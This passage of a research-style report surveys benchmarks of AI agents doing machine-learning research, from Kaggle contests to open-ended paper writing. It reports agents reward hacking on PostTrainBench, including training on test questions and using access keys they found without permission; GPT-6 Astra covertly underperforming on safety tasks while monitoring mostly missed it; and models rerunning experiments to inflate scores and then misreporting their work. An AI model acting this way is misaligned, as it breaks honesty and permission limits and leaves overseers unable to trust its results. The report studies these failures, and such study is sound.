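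Today's agents also have tools that the original contestants lacked. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), the small open model Gemma 12B wrote a program for the contest about insulting comments that scored 0.88 on the test set, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gold threshold was 0.83, and the program would have placed among the top five human teams, probably because anyone can now download a language model that processes text much better than the software available at the time. In 2024, agents won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 but rarely in more recent ones, which were also often harder.

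The new test sets also add some uncertainty. In a contest to find ink in ancient scrolls, the original training data had only three samples, so Chan and colleagues used two for training and one for testing. A contest on kidney images has a test set of three samples. Chan and colleagues checked that sample entries scored about the same on the old and new data, but they still say the comparison with humans is not like for like. In the contest about atoms, one of the files is missing the structures of the test molecules. Four other contests include information that gives away the test answers, and in the pizza contest a single column of the data does so. Chan and colleagues have put off the repairs until a second version of the benchmark so that existing scores remain comparable.

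Even comparisons between agents are often unequal. The systems in Chen and colleagues' table had 12 to 48 hours per contest and ran on hardware ranging from one older GPU to two of the fastest. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports that ML-Master 2.0 had also practised on 407 other Kaggle contests beforehand. The human teams had weeks or months and could use any machines they owned.

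The organisers of each contest have already done part of the research, which is the most important limit on what a medal shows about automating it. Before the contest about atoms began, the chemists had decided that a fast prediction was worth having, assembled millions of examples and chosen how to measure error. An agent can run hundreds of experiments overnight because it can use that measure to see which ones worked. *FML-bench* (2025) adds that the contests focus largely on handling data, managing experiments and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. An agent can also win a medal with a well-known method, whereas some other benchmarks require a new one.

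### Whether coarse grading creates saturation

Dong and colleagues argue that benchmarks often saturate because of how they are graded, even when the tasks could still distinguish the best systems. Most agent benchmarks record only whether each attempt passed, which can be too coarse to rank systems of similar ability when there are only a few hundred tasks. On SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard in September 2026, the top ten agents were within 3.6 points of each other, and no two differed significantly. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of a typical agent's passing patches, an error far larger than the gaps between adjacent agents' scores.

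Pass/fail grading also gives no credit for doing better than the pass mark. Dong and colleagues show this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which each program earns a numerical score. The top ten models fell into three distinct groups when graded by contest score, but all ten tied when the same runs were graded by whether each beat the median human, even though nearly half of the runs across all models had beaten that mark. Because the runs were the same, the grading alone had produced the saturation. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separated the newest models, but 89% of the models released before 2026 then scored zero on every task.

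They propose a graded score instead. If J is the result, J_base a simple baseline and J_ref a strong human or expert result, then

score = log(J ÷ J_base) ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. A solution that fails the basic checks scores 0. Suppose that the task is to speed up a program and an expert has made it four times as fast. An agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. Dong and colleagues chose the logarithm because it gives every doubling the same credit, whatever the units. The maximum keeps one extraordinary result from dominating the average.

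This score separates the leaders on ALE-Bench as well as the official one does, but a graded score does not help on MLE-bench. Kaggle metrics often have no natural zero, so Dong and colleagues used a version without logarithms, in which the median human entry scores 0 and a gold medal scores 1. It divided the top ten systems into three groups, whereas medals divided them into four. Their version of Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, on which 1 means a tie, rose from 0.10 to 0.73. Extreme values in a few contests obscured the differences between systems in all the others. Only 10.8% of the runs beat the gold-medal score, so a finer score could reveal little ability that medals had missed.

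Medal counts also have problems. *MLE-World* (2026) compares several agents on a smaller set of contests and finds that one contest produced 17 of the 31 gold medals. One agent won twice as many golds as another but submitted valid entries less often and ranked about 10 percentile points lower on average. *MLE-World* therefore ranks agents by their average percentile among the human teams. Percentiles cannot exceed 100, so this measure also avoids the extreme values that spoiled Dong and colleagues' graded score. Li and colleagues' best system averages 89.0% on this measure.

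The re-scoring weakens any argument that saturation shows AI has mastered a skill. Saturation depends partly on where a benchmark's designers set the pass mark, and a system that barely clears it scores the same as one that far exceeds it. For the same reason, a flat line near 100% isn't evidence that progress has stopped. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and three models tied on the number of passes. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all three always passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it 1.3 times as fast.

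Finer grading can show how much better one system is than another only if the task has a quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found no such quantity in any of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks they examined. Every MLE-bench contest has one, and the benchmark's scores are strong evidence that agents can prepare data, train models and choose between them. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model that could solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Agents now solve more than three quarters of it, so that prediction can now be tested on tasks where the agent must do more of the researcher's work.

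## Machine-learning research tasks with an automatic score

Chan and colleagues predicted that success in Kaggle contests would carry over to AI research, and several newer benchmarks can test this. Their tasks come from AI development, such as training a language model, speeding up a training program or finding a method that beats the published ones. A program still grades the result, so the agent knows from the start what counts as success.

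The human baseline varies widely. An agent may be compared with one expert given eight hours, a company's whole training team, or the best method published in a research field.

### Agents and experts on the same seven tasks

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest and fairest comparison between agents and people. It gave both groups seven research-engineering tasks. One task is to write a faster kernel, a low-level program for a graphics chip. Another is to train the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Each competitor gets a working solution to start from, a way to score progress, and a machine with one to six H100s (powerful chips for AI work).

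Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the designers' strong solution. Wijk and colleagues compared people and agents given the same total time, counting the best result from all the attempts that fit within it. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32.

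People made better use of extra time because they kept improving their solutions. The agents produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these scored close to zero, but occasionally one was excellent. Two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each wrote a kernel that beat those of all nine experts who had tried the task.

One model, Claude Opus 4.6, has since come close to solving RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which calculates pass rates from METR's later logs, reports that it passed 97% of its runs. No other model in the data passed more than 62%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, and o1-preview passed about 1%. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 25%, fewer than the older GPT-5 (38%), so the rates may be noisy or sensitive to the set-up. Pass rates also can't show whether agents now keep improving over 32 hours as people did.

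Wijk and colleagues warn that their tasks are smaller than those in real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback. They also published the tasks and the agents' logs, so later models may have been trained on both.

### Training a language model in ten hours

A newly trained language model can only continue a text. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through further training, known as post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do this job. The agent receives a small base model and a target benchmark, and has ten hours on one H100 to raise the model's score. It can search the web but is given no code or training data. Four base models and seven target benchmarks make 28 combinations.

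In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a Google model better at writing short Python programs. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. After nearly six hours, training hit a time limit with 38% of the work done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed a missing file that stopped the model from loading, and used the remaining time to train on a slightly larger scale. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

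Rank and colleagues compare the agents with the models' human developers, whose own post-trained versions average 51.1%. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. Before post-training, the models score 7.5%, or 18.1% if the prompt includes a few worked examples, so the agent's ten hours of training added only 5.1 points to the score from a better prompt. Clark, writing in May, put the best agents at 25% to 28%.

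Scores have risen since. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, each using its developer's scaffold. The TrainExplorer system reached 39.0% with the open model GLM-5.2.

The average hides large differences between targets, partly because the benchmark weights them unequally. Each target's weight is proportional to

1 ÷ (score of the official models − score of the base models)

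Targets on which the developers themselves gained little therefore count most. The weights below follow from that formula:

| Target | Weight | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 23% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 22% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 18% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Short programs | 11% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
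| School mathematics | 9% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Creative writing | 9% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Function calling | 7% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |

Contest mathematics and creative writing account for about 60% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the official models. In function calling, where a model must produce a correctly formatted command for another program, the agents beat the developers.

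The comparison is unfair to both the agent and the developers. The agent has only ten GPU-hours, while official post-training takes expert teams and thousands of GPU-hours. But the developers need a model that does well on many tasks, and the agent can raise one score even if the model gets worse at everything else.

*TrainExplorer* also suggests why the agents scored low. They tended to settle on a familiar training method and then adjust its details, often changing several things at once, so they could not tell which change had helped. The TrainExplorer scaffold has the agent pick candidate methods from a library of more than 300 papers and change one component at a time. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% with an ordinary scaffold and 7.3 points more with TrainExplorer. Some of the gain comes from human help, since the developers built the library around the subjects PostTrainBench covers.

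Reward hacking, or raising a score in a way the designers did not intend, is a recurring problem. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on test questions, downloading finished models instead of training their own, and generating data without permission using access keys they had found. A language model now checks each run for training on test questions and for swapped models, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score, so the reliability of the results depends on that check.

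### Making a training program faster

The steepest rise in this group comes from a test that Anthropic runs on its own models. The agent gets a program that trains a small language model and must make the program run as fast as possible. According to the figures Clark cites, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

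Mythos Preview's speed-up of 52 times is 13 times as large as the person's speed-up of 4 times, but it is about 5.7 doublings compared with two. On the logarithmic scale that Dong and colleagues propose, Mythos Preview therefore scores about 2.9 and the person scores 1. Nobody has reported how large a speed-up a person could achieve in a week. The result also depends on how inefficient the original program was, and the code that companies use for their largest training runs presumably has much less room for improvement.

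The test is one of six AI research tasks in a suite that Anthropic lists in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5. The others include writing kernels, forecasting time series and building a compiler. Anthropic does not treat high scores on such tasks as a sign that its models can replace its staff. It judged Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 again placed the model well below them, and reported that METR's outside testing agreed. METR's agreement is useful because a company has some interest in finding that its model is below a danger threshold.

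### Beating the best published method

An agent can make a program faster or train a model better without having a new idea. Three benchmarks from 2026 compare agents with the best methods in the research literature, so an agent has to come up with a method at least as good.

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 problems from 17 machine-learning papers. The agent gets a problem, a dataset and a metric, but no starting code. In one task, it must build a model that judges how similar two sentences are. Agents beat the best published result on four tasks and fell short on sixteen. The models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and several open models, were already old or small when the results appeared in February 2026, so the sixteen failures show little about the best agents of late 2026. The four successes may overstate the agents' ability, because agents could use pretrained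 models that may not have existed when people set the records.

For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five prize-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each, but kept the data, the grading code and the older methods. They checked that each removed method still produced the published result in this set-up. An agent then had up to 24 hours on one GPU to invent its own method.

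The GPT-5 agent beat the older methods in one of its 15 runs. That run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, also beat the paper's own method. One success in 15 runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. On average, the agent produced valid results for 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to a further dataset or setting. It usually stopped making progress after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe agents that gave up too early, managed their time badly and trusted weak hypotheses too much. Scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also did very well occasionally but failed often.

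*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these benchmarks and has the strictest rules for what counts as a better method. It contains 140 tasks in 12 fields, from language models to robotics. In each task, the agent may change a single component of a machine-learning system, such as the rule that updates a model during training. It can see the complete code of at least three strong human methods. It cannot change the grading or exceed a limit on the number of parameters. Lyu and colleagues found that without this limit, some agents beat the best human method just by making their models bigger.

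The worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. For a measure with no upper limit, let r be the agent's improvement over the worst method divided by the best method's improvement over it. The score is then

100 × (3^r − 1) ÷ (3^r + 1)

A method scores 50 if it matches the best method (r = 1) and 80 if it improves twice as much (r = 2). Each task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The task score is the geometric mean of the scores in those settings, so an agent can't make up for a method that fails in one setting by excelling in the others. A method that scores 64, 64 and 1 gets 16, where an ordinary average would give 43.

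The best human methods average only 42.6, because no single method is best on every measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. An agent could have scored about 42.6 by resubmitting the best method it had been shown, but the agents were instructed to produce a new one, which was usually worse. Opus 4.6 did beat the human average in robotics and optimisation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it in optimisation and deep learning.

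Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents find it easier to tune an existing method than to invent one, but this holds mainly for weaker models. When they rewrote the instructions to ask for engineering improvements, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed.

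A further experiment tested how agents plan research. On five tasks about training language models, the agents normally got three tests of a full-sized model. Lyu and colleagues instead let them divide the computing power for two of those tests among up to 20 tests on smaller models or less data. This is closer to how researchers work, and it gave the agents strictly more choice, but four of the five agents did worse. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the computing power it could divide. The experiment is small, but it suggests that these models were poor at deciding which small experiments would be informative about a full-sized one.

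The benchmark's biggest weakness is how tightly it limits the agents. In the main experiment, an agent had 20 actions, including three tests, to compete with the best work in a field. Few human researchers would succeed under those conditions. More attempts helped on simple tasks, though the gains soon levelled off. On a harder task, even with more attempts, the agent did not match the best human method.

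### How far success carries over

The results so far are:

| Benchmark | Reported | Model | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Passed 97% of runs | 24% of eight-hour expert attempts matched the designers' solution |
| PostTrainBench | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 51.1% (official models) |
| PostTrainBench | November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 51.1% |
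| PostTrainBench | November 2026 | GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 51.1% |
| Anthropic's speed test | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times as fast | 4 times in four to eight hours |
| Anthropic's speed test | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times as fast | 4 times in four to eight hours |
| AIRS-Bench | February 2026 | GPT-4o, o3-mini and four open models | Ahead on 4 of 20 tasks | Best published results |
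| ResearchGym | February 2026 | GPT-5 | Beat older methods in 1 of 15 runs | Published methods |
| MLS-Bench | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0 | 42.6 (best human methods) |

Agents appear to have mastered the engineering tasks and to struggle with those that need a new method, but part of that pattern comes from which models were tested. This report has no results from the best models of late 2026 on the three benchmarks that compare agents with published methods. It does have them for PostTrainBench, where the best score among agents with ordinary scaffolds rose by more than half between March and November, so the low scores on the other three are probably out of date.

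Claude Opus 4.6 allows a cleaner comparison because it was tested on three of these benchmarks. It passed nearly all its runs on RE-Bench, but scored less than half of what the official models did on PostTrainBench and did worse on MLS-Bench than the methods it had been given. It had also passed every task on the corrected CORE-Bench, so in early 2026 a model could saturate one benchmark of research skills and still fall well short of the human standard on others. This makes saturation without full automation look quite likely, and the strength of the whole inference depends on how likely that is.

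### New ideas that a program can check

Low scores on MLS-Bench might suggest that AI cannot have good new ideas. Two results from later in 2026 make that hard to maintain.

The first comes from AI safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is a stronger result than a high score on RE-Bench, because the agents had to find the remedy themselves. But people had already identified each failure and worked out how to measure it, which is often the hard part of safety research. Remedies that work on small models may also not work on large ones.

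The second comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude had found it under his guidance, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In early December *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by brute search, made up a smaller share of AI's results than of people's. AI can produce new ideas of the highest quality when a computer can check them. But Lean can confirm that a proof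 is correct, whereas a machine-learning experiment gives a noisy result that may not hold for a larger model.

### Why gradable tasks improve fastest

The program that grades a benchmark can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as one of the three main methods of post-training.

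Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a test that became a training method. It first checked whether an agent had completed an office task by looking at the state of a database afterwards. Microsoft then used the same check as the reward in training, according to Jaloza's *ThinkingBox* (2026). SnipVote's *Turning Database Grading into RL Rewards* (2026) reports that the average success rate of one open model rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

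The method Microsoft used compares a model's attempts at a task with one another, so it learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability p and makes n attempts, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, that chance is about 8% when the model succeeds 1% of the time, 57% when it succeeds 10% of the time and 99% when it succeeds half the time. It falls to 8% again when the model succeeds 99% of the time. This may be one reason benchmark scores often stay low for a long time, rise very quickly and then level off. A few early successes on a gradable task, like the single good run on ResearchGym, can therefore be the start of a rapid rise.

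Cost limits how many attempts a company can make at a task, even when a program can score them. Rank and colleagues put the computing cost of a PostTrainBench attempt at up to about $30, so 10,000 attempts would cost at most about $300,000, which a large AI company can easily afford. A program could also grade the result of a full-scale training run, but no company could pay for thousands of such runs. Lyu and colleagues call this problem "scalable discovery under unscalable verification".

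Researchers have already begun to train AI systems on tasks like those in MLS-Bench. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains agents on artificial tasks, some of which draw on the same sources as MLS-Bench, and tests them on MLS-Bench-Lite, a selection of 30 tasks. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains models to predict which research ideas are worth testing. Its training data came partly from tasks in MLS-Bench-Lite, which it also uses to test the system. Both papers disclose the overlap. If others train on similar tasks, scores on MLS-Bench could rise quickly without an equal rise in the ability to invent methods.

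Lyu and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they trained an open model on two of their tasks while hiding one of the settings in which they would test its methods. Scores held steady or rose in the visible settings but fell in the hidden ones. Training on a wide variety of tasks should reduce this problem, and the progress on FrontierCode's private tasks suggests that much of what models learn about coding transfers to new tasks. It is much less clear whether skill at inventing methods also transfers.

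### Scores that are too low

A model's score may understate what it can do, for example because its developer has deliberately restricted it. In June 2026 Willison drew attention to safeguards that Anthropic had described in the documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They made Claude less effective at developing frontier language models, for example at building the software for large training runs. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on such work would have measured the safeguards along with the model, possibly without knowing it. Anthropic later described a version that passes these requests to an Opus model.

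A model may also underperform without being told to. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as AI capabilities research, but about 10% when they were described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

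The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of these tasks. But Astra did not refuse, and anyone who judged its ability from the safety tasks alone would have underestimated it by more than a third.

The finding matters for automation as well as measurement, because a company cannot leave research to a system that may do it badly without anyone noticing. On these tasks, a grading program recorded the poor performance, but OpenAI's monitoring of the model as it worked mostly missed it.

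## Research tasks where the agent must choose and judge the work

In the tests so far, the agent could usually get feedback from a program on how close it was to a good result. Several tests from 2026 remove some or all of that feedback, so the agent has to choose an approach and judge the evidence itself.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so the agents could not look up the findings or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows the original study without seeing it.

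One question, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how to control the persona, or character, that a language model adopts. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about how to detect when a type of model that makes predictions from tables receives data that differs from its training data. The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and advised on how much computing power the work would need.

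Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, a separate GPU budget and web access. It could hand work to other agents, one of which acted as a referee, reading only the finished paper and filling in a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send its drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

Earlier tests of AI research relied on ordinary peer review. At a 2025 workshop, one of three papers from Sakana AI's AI Scientist system scored above the acceptance threshold in blind review. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many cheaply produced papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

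The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers:

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

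The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews by email and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. People stepped in only to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators before the experiment, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about error loops expected the agents to get stuck in one.

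The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent working on personas found that training only on the style of such answers did not, which interested the graders.

### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure. The most basic was poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The agent working on tables tried six statistics of its own design, mostly on data it had artificially altered. When none worked, it concluded that looking inside the model gave no advantage in detecting changed data. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal was possible.

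The agent's own referee had made the same objection. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the referees never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents' second failure was to respond by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed a better experiment. David Africa, who graded the other paper, noticed that his agent's ideas became "narrower and less interesting" with every hypothesis it gave up.

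The agents were also bad at starting over. The one working on tables abandoned all six of its approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a seventh, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their instructions may have encouraged this, because the agent had to write a paper and could not simply report that it had failed. Even so, a person with that much time left would probably have tried something else.

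Fourth, the agents used their resources poorly. Both could check their budgets at any time, but each spent less than half of its money for using Claude. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models estimate how much work fits into an hour from human writing, and so don't account for being able to revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

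Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. On a project lasting days, an agent must repeatedly summarize its earlier work to fit the amount of text its model can handle, and those summaries can omit rules from the first day.

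Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results in the final papers. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

### How much two papers can show

Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%, which would make two failures about as likely as not. The logs are more informative than the grades because the same mistakes appeared in all five runs, including two pilot runs and a later one with a different model.

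The scaffold may also have limited the agents' performance. The bug in OpenClaw kept crashing their sessions, forcing 14 restarts in one run and five in the other. Each restart lost some of the agent's context. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators said the scaffold might explain a failure. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news article, also cites an expert who thinks a stricter scaffold would solve some of the problems.

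To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found real data that had changed over time, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. How the agent handles money and time therefore seems to depend on the set-up, but the experiments were weak with both scaffolds. Kirgis and colleagues put less work into adapting Codex than OpenClaw, so a better scaffold might still help.

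The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. The AI reviewers had no such stake and raised many of the same objections, but their verdicts were milder. Because both papers were bad, the results don't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. The organisers also had views of their own. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improving AI is near. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them and plan to bring opponents into the core team next time.

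The study also had no human comparison group. RE-Bench gave people and agents the same tasks and hours, but this study judged Opus 4.8 against months of work by a whole team. It is good evidence that Opus 4.8 could not replace the team behind a strong paper, but it can't show that a researcher with six days and the same budget would have done better.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares the agent's work with a discovery that people have already made, so it does not rely on graders' opinions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing method, the baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times as many as an agent gets in PostTrainBench, and no internet access.

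The hidden standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. An agent could measure whether its own method improved on the baseline, so it did have a score to follow, but it had to come up with the idea, choose the experiments and decide when to stop. Its result is the share of the human gain that it achieved:

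(agent's method − baseline) ÷ (SDPO − baseline)

Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. The baseline could have used that extra time for more training, so Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. They also counted only the part of the gain that came from a permitted change to the method. With both adjustments, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. With invented scores of 50 for the baseline and 60 for SDPO, Sol's method would drop from 53.5 to 51.5. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to.

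The excluded part of the gain came from luck. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. As with validation scores in Kaggle contests, the best score from many runs overstates how good the method is. A Kaggle agent can make this mistake unintentionally, but the transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

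By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still could not match the paper's published score. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, although it had searched for the name in the code it received. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but it also fell short of the published score.

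Thinking of the method was therefore only part of the difficulty. This is consistent with RECLAIM, where agents did much worse when they had to write a paper's code themselves. It is also evidence against the idea that AI has mastered the engineering and lacks only research taste, at least when the engineering means getting an unfamiliar training method to work.

The comparison is hard on the agents in one respect, because Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had succeeded, and many human projects of this size presumably lead nowhere. Nobody has measured how often a research team with 3,000 GPU-hours would find something as good. The evaluation also covers only one discovery so far. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI R&D, but add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

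### What a misleading report costs

Both models gave misleading accounts of their work on InnovationEval. Sol did not mention its reruns, and Fable 5 mentioned its own only in passing and only for some measurements. Both described their inventions in detail, although the inventions did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye do not accuse the models of outright falsehoods and leave open whether they were cheating, confused or inconsistent, but the accounts mislead anyone who has to use the results whatever the cause.

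A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that an agent's project succeeds with probability p and saves a researcher H hours when it does, and that checking a project takes C hours. If the researcher has to check every project, the average saving is

p × H − C

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a project, and success saves the researcher 100 hours. If the researcher has to check every result, delegation saves an average of 5 hours per project when each check takes 5 hours, but loses 5 hours when each check takes 15. If the agent always admits its failures, the researcher needs to check only the one project in ten that it reports as a success, so the average saving is 8.5 hours even when a check takes 15. These numbers are invented, but they show that an agent that usually fails can still be useful if its reports are reliable. If it reports failures as successes, checking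 its work can take more time than the agent saves.

The agents in the shadow evaluations reported their failures honestly, but their writing was hard to follow. Africa described his agent's paper as "dense and heavily hedged", so much so that it was often unclear what the agent had done. It isn't known why these agents were more honest than those in InnovationEval. The models were mostly different, which may be part of the reason. The tasks may also matter, because InnovationEval gave agents a number they could raise by rerunning, while a lucky run is less likely to satisfy a referee who wants a better idea.

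### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models. Alongside longer versions of the tasks behind its time horizons, METR now uses tasks that call for judgement. In one, models design new evaluations and METR's researchers score them. Designing evaluations is part of AI R&D, and METR can judge the designs well because its staff design evaluations themselves.

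Accounts of the result conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The same article quotes METR's view that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if METR can find a design acceptable without wanting to run it, or if the first statement refers mostly to older models. The article does not explain the discrepancy, so the claim that none was useful is not a firm finding. The improvement over the year is easier to accept because METR made that comparison itself. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

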